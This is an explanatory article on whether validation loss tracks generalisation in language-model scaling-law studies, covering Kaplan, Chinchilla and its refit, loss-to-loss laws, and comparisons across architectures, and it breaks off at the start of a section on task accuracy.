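# Validation loss as a measure of generalisation in scaling-law studies, and how far it holds across architectures

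## What validation loss measures and why scaling studies adopted it

Validation loss measures how well a language model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict this loss from model size, the amount of training text and the computing power used. Developers use them to decide how large a model to build, and forecasters use them to estimate what later models will be able to do.

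Low validation loss often serves as a proxy for what people want from a model, such as answering questions or writing working code. For this to work, a model that predicts one body of text better must also predict other bodies of text better, and better prediction must lead to higher task scores. Both relationships must also hold across architectures, meaning the ways a model's internal computations fit together. The first scaling studies tested only parts of this.

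### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Before a model can process text, a separate program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the tokens in their corpus averaged 4.3 characters.

At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and a probability of one in ten costs 2.30. The average over a text of $T$ tokens is the cross-entropy loss, in units called nats per token:

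$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$. A model with a perplexity of 10 does as well, on average, as one that narrows each choice down to ten equally likely tokens.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The cat sat down" the probabilities 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, so the total loss is $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$ nats, or 1.15 nats per token, and the perplexity is 3.16. Now suppose a second model has a coarser tokeniser that splits the sentence into two tokens, and it also gives the sentence a probability of 0.01. Its loss is 2.30 nats per token and its perplexity is 10, so it looks far worse than the first model even though it predicts the sentence equally well.

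Bits per byte gets rid of this artefact by dividing by the length of the text itself:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

The sentence takes up 16 bytes, so both models have a loss of $4.61/(0.693 \times 16) = 0.415$ bits per byte. At Kaplan's 4.3 characters per token, a loss of 3 nats per token is almost exactly one bit per character, and a character in plain English text nearly always takes one byte. This conversion is necessary for comparing models with different tokenisers, but most scaling laws don't need it because they compare models within one family.

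No model can bring the loss to zero, because many sentences could continue in several reasonable ways and even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability among them. The loss of that perfect predictor is the entropy of the text. Researchers can't observe this entropy directly, so they infer it from the shape of their fitted curves, but the estimate is sensitive to how the curves are fitted.

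### What held-out text tests

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. In pre-training, the first and by far the longest stage of training, developers adjust them to lower the loss on a very large corpus. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on much less material to turn it into an assistant or a specialised model. The classic scaling laws describe the model at the end of pre-training.

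A large enough model can memorise passages, so its loss on training text may be lower than its loss on new text. Researchers therefore hold out some text for evaluation. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for testing. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, instead used smoothed training loss, on the grounds that a model that sees each passage only once is always predicting text that is new to it. This no longer holds once developers repeat their data, because training loss and held-out loss then diverge. In the early scaling papers, though, "validation loss", "test loss" and "final pre-training loss" all refer to roughly the same quantity.

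A random held-out split tests generalisation in the statistical sense, which is whether a model does well on fresh examples from the same source as its training examples. People also use the word for predicting text from a different source, as when a model trained on web pages has to predict novels or computer code, and for performing tasks, such as passing an exam or fixing a bug, where the output is an answer and not a probability. A random split tests neither of these directly. *SuperValid* (2026) describes the established scaling laws as laws about held-out data from the training distribution. It proposes purpose-made validation text from outside that distribution for tracking abilities in a given field.

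### Before loss was the standard

Scaling studies did not use cross-entropy as a common measure at first. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) covered machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and mostly used the error measure each field already used. For translation this was the share of wrong tokens, and for speech the share of wrong characters. Language modelling was the only task for which it used cross-entropy alone.

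Their procedure set the pattern for later work. They shuffled a training set and divided it into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, with sizes spanning two to three orders of magnitude. They searched for the best model size for each subset and scored all the models on a single validation set that shared no examples with the training data. They wrote that the validation set had to be large enough "to approximate true generalization error with low variance". The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

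In all four fields the error followed a power law, $\varepsilon(m) = \alpha m^{\beta}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. The exponents lay between about −0.07 and −0.35, much closer to zero than the −0.5 or −1 that existing theory predicted. For models that predict whole words, the exponent was −0.066. At that exponent, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 4.4%, and if the curve held far enough, halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much data.

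The word-level experiments compared LSTMs, the recurrent networks then in common use, with recurrent highway networks, which have a considerably different internal structure. Their scaling exponents matched to within about 1%. A four-layer LSTM did about 1.5% worse than a two-layer one at every data size but improved at the same rate. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design shifts the curve down without making it steeper, and recommended comparing architectures on small datasets and scaling up the best one. They warned that a badly initialised model can do no better than guessing on a dataset large enough for other models to learn from. Their recommendation was also broader than their evidence, which covered only a few recurrent designs and their performance on text from the training source.

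The image results are an early hint that relying on any one measure may be a problem. For the same classifiers on the same images, three measures of error all fell as the amount of data grew, but at different rates. The exponent was −0.35 for cross-entropy, −0.31 for how often the first guess was wrong, and −0.49 for how often the top five guesses missed the right label.

Two years later Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula. They defined generalisation error as any performance measure on a held-out test set, which meant cross-entropy for their three language datasets and classification error for their six image datasets. Leaving out a factor that handles the transition from random guessing, their formula was

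$$\varepsilon(m,n) = a\,n^{-\alpha} + b\,m^{-\beta} + c_\infty$$

with $n$ now the size of the dataset and $m$ the number of parameters. The constant $c_\infty$ is an error that no amount of data or size removes. From models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, the formula predicted the full-scale error to within about 5%, on both an image benchmark and a collection of Wikipedia articles. This is essentially the Chinchilla formula, a little over two years early and at a small scale: the largest language model in the study had 41 million parameters.

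### Kaplan's two encouraging findings

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, dropped the other fields and the other measures. They studied language models, nearly all of them transformers (the architecture that relates every token to the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention), and made cross-entropy their principal metric. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the tables that convert tokens into vectors. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss followed

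$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

so that doubling the number of parameters $N$ multiplied the loss by 0.95. Similar laws held for dataset size, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with 0.050. The constant $N_c$ depends on the tokeniser and has no deeper meaning. What impressed readers was the range. The trend in model size ran over six orders of magnitude with no visible bend.

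Two further results encouraged people to read the loss as more than a score on one corpus.

Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They then measured the models' loss on Wikipedia, Common Crawl (a broad scrape of the web) and two collections of books. As the models grew, the loss on each of these fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2. Loss was higher on the other corpora, by an amount that differed between them but stayed roughly constant for each, growing only very slowly with model size. Improvements on WebText2 therefore carried over almost in full to unfamiliar text.

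"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also tested whether the way a model reached its loss affected how well it generalised. It compared small models trained to convergence with a single large model at successive points in its training. When the partly trained large model and a fully trained small one had equal loss on WebText2, they also had about the same loss on the other corpora. Depth made no difference either among models with about 1.5 billion parameters each, except that a 12-layer model overfitted one of the book collections, which happened in no other experiment. The paper concluded that generalisation to other text "depends almost exclusively on the in-distribution validation loss".

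This is good evidence within the range tested, and the comparison across training stages makes it stronger than a correlation with size alone. But every model was trained on the same corpus, so the experiment could not show what happens when two models reach equal loss from different data. The test corpora were all web pages, encyclopaedia articles or books, with none devoted to code or mathematics. The models varied in size, depth and training time, but all were transformers. Later researchers replaced the constant offset with fitted curves. For example, *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) uses a shifted power law.

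Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's shape had little effect on its loss. When they held the parameter count fixed and varied the number of layers, their width, the size of the feed-forward blocks and the number of attention heads, the loss changed by a few percent at most. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. For example, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, clearly departed from the trend.

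On Kaplan's curve for model size, removing about a third of a model's parameters raises its loss by 3%. That reduction is small compared with six orders of magnitude, but it matters to someone choosing between two designs of the same size.

Shape is a setting within one architecture, and the same paper contains evidence that changing the architecture did matter. LSTMs trained on the same data matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones, where a good prediction depends on text further back. The headline loss is an average over all 1,024 positions, so it would show that an LSTM was somewhat worse but not where in the passage. Transformers that reuse the same parameters at several layers did slightly better than standard ones with the same number of parameters, and slightly worse than standard ones with the same amount of compute. The common paraphrase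 of the paper, that architecture barely affects loss, is therefore too broad.

Kaplan and colleagues listed it as an open question whether lower loss would improve performance on language tasks, and suspected that smooth improvement in the loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. They also said they had no solid theory of why the power laws held. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power-law decline as unclear.

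### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues asked a budgeting question. Given a fixed amount of computing power, how should a developer divide it between a bigger model and more training text? They trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

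where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by finite model size, since even the best possible transformer with $N$ parameters predicts less well than the ideal predictor. $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by finite training, since the real model is trained for a limited number of steps on a limited sample and so predicts less well than that best transformer.

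The size penalty is defined over the set of all transformers with $N$ parameters. Another architecture is a different set of functions, so it has its own $A$ and $\alpha$, and quite possibly its own $B$ and $\beta$, because it may be easier or harder to train. Only $E$ is independent of the architecture. It depends on the text and, when loss is measured in nats per token, on the tokeniser. So the formula predicts the loss of bigger transformers from smaller ones, but it doesn't guarantee that another architecture with the same loss would behave the same way.

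The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original figures and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Published in 2022 | Refitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
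| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The discrepancy arose mainly because the original fitting program averaged errors where it should have summed them, and so stopped before it had found the best fit. Rounding the exponents in print made the discrepancy worse. The published constants had implied about 70 tokens per parameter, in conflict with the paper's two other methods. The refit gives about 20, which supports the paper's central advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion. But it also moved the estimate of the irreducible loss, the supposed entropy of text, by 0.13 nats, with hardly any new information about text. Measuring progress as distance from the irreducible loss therefore relies on an uncertain estimate.

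DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained with about the same computing power, but had 70 billion parameters and used 1.4 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, Gopher's size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.13, which gives a predicted loss of 2.00 nats per token. Chinchilla's penalties are both about 0.08, which gives a predicted loss of 1.97, only about 0.03 lower.

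Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on tasks. It scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and averaged 65.1% against 54.4% on 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. Hoffmann and colleagues relied on these results more than on the language-modelling ones, since a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on the test passages. Many readers found the task results persuasive because a law fitted only to loss had led to a model that was better at nearly everything.

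However, the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher covered only two models, and Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and a slightly altered tokeniser. The models had closely similar training data and almost the same architecture, which makes this close to the easiest case for using loss as a guide to performance. Even so, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

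The bits-per-byte scores from the same paper complicate Kaplan's finding of parallel improvement. Chinchilla beat Gopher on all 19 reported parts of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, but the margin ranged from about 3% on mathematics problems to 16% on old books, where leaked test passages may have helped. Jurassic-1, a model from AI21 Labs similar in size to GPT-3, had a higher loss than Chinchilla on most parts of the Pile but a clearly lower loss on mathematics problems (1.037 against 1.111) and on chat logs from a technical support channel (0.857 against 1.026). Jurassic-1 was trained on different data, and when training data differ, which model has the lower loss can depend on the text used to test them.

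Hoffmann and colleagues also explained why Kaplan's advice had differed so much from theirs. For ten times the computing power, Kaplan had recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times more data. Part of the reason was that Kaplan had used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink over time, for runs of every length. A run measured partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs looked less effective than they were. Validation loss is easy to measure, but it depends on the training recipe as well as the model's size and design, so a difference in loss between two architectures may partly reflect how they were trained.

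### Why researchers still choose it

Validation loss is easy to measure because held-out text already contains the correct token for every prediction, so a developer can score millions of predictions without writing questions or grading answers. It also reflects improvements that accuracy misses. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 2%, its loss falls, even though its best guess is still wrong and its accuracy hasn't changed. Loss also varies little between runs with different random seeds, by about 0.02 nats according to Kaplan and colleagues.

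These advantages matter most for small models, which often score near chance on task benchmarks. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), for example, used both validation loss and eight task benchmarks to look for the best batch size (how much text the model processes before each parameter update) in models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Task accuracy fluctuated between saved checkpoints, and plotting it against batch size did not always give the single-valleyed curve expected of a reliable signal. Where it did, the best batch size agreed with the one from validation loss, near 64 at every model size. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the comparison leaves out the badly shaped curves, where a disagreement could have shown up.

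Scaling papers now tend to justify using validation loss in a sentence. In *M³ Scaling Law*, Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada (2026) study how best to train models for languages with little available text, using held-out loss in the target language as their main measure. They justify this by noting that it is common practice in scaling research and that earlier work found the loss correlates with task performance. They also report a preliminary check of their own on Japanese benchmarks. They had only enough computing power for one run per configuration, so they had good reason to want a measure with little noise.

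*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) calls validation loss "a sufficient statistic for downstream capability", which means that once the loss is known, nothing else about the training run helps to predict how capable the model is. In its experiments, runs that repeated their data and runs that used paraphrases of it fell on a single curve relating loss to capability. This supports the claim for those two ways of extending a dataset but does not test it across architectures. One of the two capability measures was also itself a loss, in bits per byte, on benchmarks rewritten as text to predict. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports a nearly linear relation between loss on the benchmarks themselves and task performance, but limits the claim to the range of models trained in the study.

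*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) calls validation loss a "proxy outcome", in the way that a small model is a proxy for a large one, and points out that most scaling laws target a quantity already known to scale smoothly. Their success is therefore mostly success at predicting the proxy, and even that has limits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits the original data well but predicts less accurately the more the target run's compute exceeds that of the runs used for the fit. Predicting task performance from validation loss requires a further assumption, usually that a model's average loss is enough to predict its accuracy on every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) states this assumption and tries to improve on it by keeping the separate losses on individual tokens, which the average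 discards.

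## Predicting loss on one body of text from loss on another

As Kaplan's transformers got better at predicting their own web corpus, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in step, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. That can't be true of every pair of texts. A model trained mostly on English web pages can learn only so much from them about computer code, and past some point predicting web pages better will do little for its predictions of code. A loss-to-loss law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's loss on one text from its loss on another and allows for this limit.

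### The shifted power law

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proposed a curve with four constants:

$$L_y = K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here $L_x$ is a model's loss on text $x$, normally from its training corpus, and $L_y$ is the same model's loss on another text $y$. $E_x$ is the irreducible loss on $x$. $E_y$ is the lowest loss on $y$ that a model could reach by training on the $x$ corpus alone, with unlimited parameters and data. $E_y$ is usually higher than the loss a model could reach by training on $y$ itself.

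The other two constants, $K$ and $\kappa$, relate improvement on $x$ to improvement on $y$. A model that is one nat above its floor on $x$ is $K$ nats above its floor on $y$. The exponent $\kappa$ determines how the curve bends. If $\kappa$ and $K$ are both 1, the gap between the two losses never changes, which is Kaplan's pattern. As loss falls, equal improvements on $x$ bring smaller and smaller improvements on $y$ if $\kappa$ is above 1, and larger and larger ones if it is below 1.

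As an example with invented constants, let $x$ be web text with a floor of 2.0 nats per token, let $y$ be code with a floor of 1.5, and let $K = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 1.5$. A model with a web loss of 2.5 then has a predicted code loss of $0.8 \times (2.5 - 2.0)^{1.5} + 1.5 \approx 1.78$.

| Loss on web text | Loss on code, $\kappa = 1.5$ | Loss on code, $\kappa = 1$ | Loss on code, $\kappa = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
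| 3.00 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2.50 | 1.78 | 1.90 | 2.07 |
| 2.25 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| 2.00 (floor) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The last quarter-nat of improvement on web text lowers the loss on code by only 0.10 when $\kappa = 1.5$, but by 0.40, half of the total fall in that column, when $\kappa = 0.5$. No real model reaches the floor, so when $\kappa$ is small, nobody has observed the steepest part of the curve.

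Fitting takes two steps. The researchers train a grid of models on one corpus, measure each model's loss on both texts, and fit an ordinary scaling law to each set of losses. The constant terms of those two laws are $E_x$ and $E_y$. With the floors fixed, the formula becomes a straight line in logarithms,

$$\ln(L_y - E_y) = \ln K + \kappa \ln(L_x - E_x),$$

and only its height and slope remain to be found.

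Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on each of six corpora. The corpora included general web text, educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu), mathematics (ProofPile 2) and code (StarCoder). To test the curves, they trained one 3.3-billion-parameter model per corpus, using about 20 times as much computing power as the largest run used to fit them. Most of the curves extrapolated well to these models.

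The curve was close to a straight line between most corpora, but it bent towards diminishing returns when loss on web text with little code was used to predict loss on pure code. For multiple-choice tests, they measured answer loss (the loss on the correct answer, given the question), and the curve often bent the other way, towards increasing returns. Among models trained on FineWeb-Edu, $\kappa$ was 1.08 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending to a passage, but 0.53 for science and mathematics questions from MMLU and 0.36 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They suggest that material like ARC-Easy is rare in the training text, and that models fit it only when they are large or late in training.

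The ARC-Easy curve also has a fitted floor of 0.07 nats, which would mean near-certainty about every answer. On the published constants, the 3.3-billion-parameter model would still have an answer loss of nearly 3 nats, so the curve between those two values is extrapolated. Brandfonbrener and colleagues write that when their fits fail, the most likely cause is how the floors were estimated. The Chinchilla refit gives good reason to agree, because it changed one such floor by 0.13 nats.

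### Carrying a law to a new corpus

The same formula can relate the losses of two models trained on different corpora, provided they have equal numbers of parameters and training tokens. This is useful to a developer who has fitted a scaling law for one corpus and is considering another. The old law, translated using eight small runs on the new corpus, explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variation in loss across all 88 models trained on that corpus. A new law fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45% and 97.5%, depending on the corpus.

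Predicting the answer loss of the 3.3-billion-parameter model on a new corpus was harder. These are the average errors:

| Test | Predicted from training loss on the old corpus | Predicted from answer loss on the old corpus | Predicted from computing power alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% |

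A loss-to-loss method performed best on three of the four tests, though it barely beat the simpler method on HellaSwag. An error of 10% on ARC-Easy is also large for a scaling law. Answer loss is a noisy predictor. Ordinary training loss was more reliable on two of the three harder tests and no worse on the third.

There is a mathematical catch. The Chinchilla formula adds a penalty for size to a penalty for data, and raising that sum to the power $\kappa$ does not give another sum of the same kind. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore used a different scaling law, which survives the translation:

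$$L = E + \left(a\,N^{-p} + b\,D^{-1}\right)^{q}$$

Here $a$, $b$, $p$ and $q$ are fitted constants. This law implies that the best model size for a given amount of computing power is the same for every corpus. That roughly held for their six corpora. They warned that it would fail if the architecture or the training method changed. All their models were transformers of the same design, trained with the same recipe on passages of 512 tokens.

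### Changing one factor at a time

In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues studied which choices move a loss-to-loss curve. They trained Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, which are state-space models, from scratch. A transformer can access every earlier token, whereas a state-space model reads text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. They used nine models of each architecture, with about 60 million to 420 million parameters, and three training corpora: FineWeb-Edu, C4 (a cleaned-up scrape of the web) and the Pile without its copyrighted parts. They added public models, including GPT-style transformers of up to 20 billion parameters and Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion. Saving the models at many points in training gave over 6,000 checkpoints.

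The researchers measured each checkpoint's loss on held-out text from five corpora and its answer loss on ten multiple-choice tests. When one loss is plotted against another, checkpoints from one set-up form a curve, with weak models at one end and strong ones at the other. The researchers then changed one factor, retrained, and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve. A more efficient architecture might reach a point further along the curve with the same computing power and still be on it. If its points fall off the curve, the same validation loss corresponds to a different loss on other text.

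In the published version they put a number on each change, the area between the old and new curves over an interval from 0 to 2 bits per byte:

| Factor changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Tokeniser | 0.01 |

Averaged over the interval, changing the data moved the curve by about 0.11 bits per byte, and changing the architecture moved it by about 0.01. Removing duplicates from the Pile, which leaves much the same text, was the only data change that made no visible difference. In the plots, the Llama and Mamba curves lie slightly apart, while the curves for models with different sizes, context lengths and optimiser settings overlap. The areas between the curves don't distinguish architecture from these other factors, so the smallest difference the method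 can detect may be about 0.02.

Some of the ranges tested were narrow. Context length went from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens, and the optimiser tests covered two learning rates, two schedules and two strengths of weight decay (a pull towards smaller parameters). Most runs with a second optimiser, plain Adam, failed to converge and the researchers left them out, so the result concerns the settings of one optimiser.

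### The tokeniser's disputed role

Mayilvahanan and colleagues described the tokeniser's effect differently in the two versions of this paper. In the abstract of the first, from February 2025, they wrote that the training data and the tokeniser together determine the curve. In the abstract of the version published that July at the machine-learning conference ICML, they listed the tokeniser among the factors that "generally have limited impact".

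Units probably explain part of the reversal, since the published areas are in bits per byte. The conversion formula in *Byte Language Models* (2026) includes the number of tokens per byte, which depends on both the tokeniser and the text. Suppose a new tokeniser encodes English in fewer tokens but code in more. The loss per token then rises for English and falls for code, so a curve plotted in those units moves even if the model predicts both texts exactly as well as before.

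Units can't easily explain every result, though. In the first version, a clear shift appeared between two nearly identical GPT-2 tokenisers that differed in whether they marked where each text began and ended. In the published version, one tokeniser comparison still differs from the rest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest the cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to score the next one. If they are right, model design caused the outlier. The published finding is the better guide, at least for tokenisers of the kind they tested, which all split text into words and fragments of words.

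The relationship between losses may differ for models without such a tokeniser. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compared an ordinary token-based model with four that read raw bytes. At about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ training operations, all four byte models had a lower validation loss in bits per byte than the token-based model but did much worse on the tasks. The comparison used task scores rather than answer loss, so it doesn't directly contradict the curves. But bits per byte makes the losses of such models comparable only as measures of text prediction, not of task performance.

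### The precedent in image classification

The method of changing one factor and checking whether the line changes came from computer vision. Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They started with models trained in the standard way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and plotted accuracy on the usual test images against accuracy on newly collected ones. The points fell almost exactly on a line. Every standard model did worse on the new photographs, by an amount that could be predicted from its accuracy on the usual ones.

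This gave them a way to separate robustness from general quality. If $\beta(a)$ is the accuracy on new images that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $a$, the model's effective robustness is

$$\rho = a_{\text{new}} - \beta(a).$$

A better architecture raised both accuracies but gave little or no effective robustness. Training on larger and more varied data was the only change that helped across several kinds of natural shift, and it did not always help. One model trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line, but another trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below it.

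Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the result to more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which are structured very differently from neural networks. After rescaling the accuracies, they found that a straight-line fit to accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 image test explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy on several remakes of it. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of data from the same source moved models along the line. Pre-training on a different source sometimes moved them to another line, as in tests on wildlife-camera photographs, and sometimes left them on the same one, as in tests on satellite images.

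They also offered a small theory of why this happens. Picture the images of two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift to new data changes the distance between the clouds by a factor $\alpha$ and their spread by a factor $\gamma$, and it also pushes them in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy before}),$$

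where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The slope contains nothing about the classifier. In so many dimensions a random push is nearly at right angles to whatever the classifier relies on, so it hardly matters which classifier one picks. The argument fails if the classifier already has information about the direction of the push, and extra training data from elsewhere can supply exactly that. Language models are far from this toy, but it does show how the choice of data could matter while the choice of architecture doesn't.

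Some exceptions to the vision results are severe. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets where the models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. They pointed out that a researcher who keeps only the models with the best scores on familiar data will miss this. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced such a reversal by adding many wrong labels to the training images; with only a few, the two accuracies still rose together. The reversal appeared only in models that had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels.

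### Is architecture a free choice?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that, because architecture barely changes their curves, developers can pick whichever one trains most efficiently and focus on the data. In the lay summary of *LLMs on the Line*, they make the stronger claim that models that train on the same data and reach similar training losses "will exhibit closely matched downstream test performance", whatever their architecture. They also ask whether current architectures have distinct inductive biases at all, meaning tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

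The evidence for this is narrower than the figure of 6,000 checkpoints suggests, because many checkpoints came from the same training runs and are far from independent. GPT and Llama are both transformers, so Mamba, tested in two versions, is the only substantially different architecture. The study had no mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and no hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers. Above 420 million parameters, all the Mamba models had trained on the Pile, so the comparison at larger sizes rests on one corpus. The paper argues that other architectures are unlikely to change the result because the tested families dominate the field. Their dominance makes the result important for those families, but it is little evidence that the result holds for untested designs.

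A "limited" effect of architecture may still be large enough to matter. At 4.3 characters per token, a gap of 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.03 nats per token. The refitted scaling law predicts roughly the same difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, which were 7.6 points apart on MMLU. The two gaps are on different texts, so the gap in the Mamba curve doesn't imply a 7.6-point difference on MMLU. But a method that can't resolve 0.03 nats can rule out only large effects of architecture. In the direct comparisons of Llama and Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu, Llama had lower validation loss but higher answer loss.

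*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, a later paper, supports part of the claim. It found a single curve for repeated and paraphrased text, which is consistent with the result for the deduplicated Pile because paraphrases of a corpus have much the same content as the original. But all its models, which had 14 million to 600 million parameters, used the same transformer design.

Comparisons that do vary the architecture support the claim less well, and the original study could have missed a difference partly because of averaging. Its main curves average over several validation texts and ten tests, and the loss on each text is an average over tokens. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compared the loss over all tokens with the loss on a filtered subset. Over all tokens, a transformer and a purely recurrent model had about the same loss late in training,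 and the loss of a hybrid of the two was within 0.06 nats of the transformer's. On the filtered subset, the gap between hybrid and transformer doubled to about 0.12 nats, and the recurrent model clearly beat the transformer, which changed the order of the models.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) comes closest to a true counterexample, because both of its measures are losses. It compared a transformer with full attention against hybrids in which some layers use a kind of attention that needs less compute, such as attention to only the last 128 tokens. The models had nearly the same validation loss at every amount of training data, but their perplexities on long documents differed because of their architectures. These gaps were large with little training data and shrank as training went on. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own models on up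 to 8.4 billion tokens, but on passages of at most 3,076 tokens, which are too short for much of an effect like this to appear.

The effect of training data, by far the largest in the study, also needs careful interpretation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted everything against loss on FineWeb-Edu and reported that using C4, which is also web text, did not change their conclusions. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports a case where switching the validation text from C4 to a collection of computer code changed which of two training corpora looked better for a question-answering test. The training data still shifted the curve in that case, but the direction of the shift depended on the validation text.

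*ArchSpace* (2026) is a framework for comparing architectures using the same training data and tokeniser. It first checks whether a new architecture lowers validation loss across five compute budgets, then trains billion-parameter models for longer and tests them directly on tasks.

The lay summary's phrase "downstream test performance" is also broader than what the study measured, which was answer loss. Answer loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, but to get a multiple-choice question right, a model must also assign the wrong answers lower probabilities. The FineWeb-Edu Mamba models never beat chance on two of the ten tests, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, yet their answer loss on both followed the fitted law as closely as on the other tests. When *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) scored 1.2-billion-parameter models on accuracy, two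 changes to the attention mechanism raised validation loss by only 2.4% and 3.0% but failed on the tasks. A third modification, which raised loss by 13%, did about as badly as its loss would suggest.

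## From loss to task accuracy

Answer loss measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, while most benchmarks count correct answers. As loss falls smoothly, that count may rise smoothly, stay flat and then jump, or never rise. Much of this variation comes from how a benchmark turns probabilities into a score.

### Answers that must be exactly right

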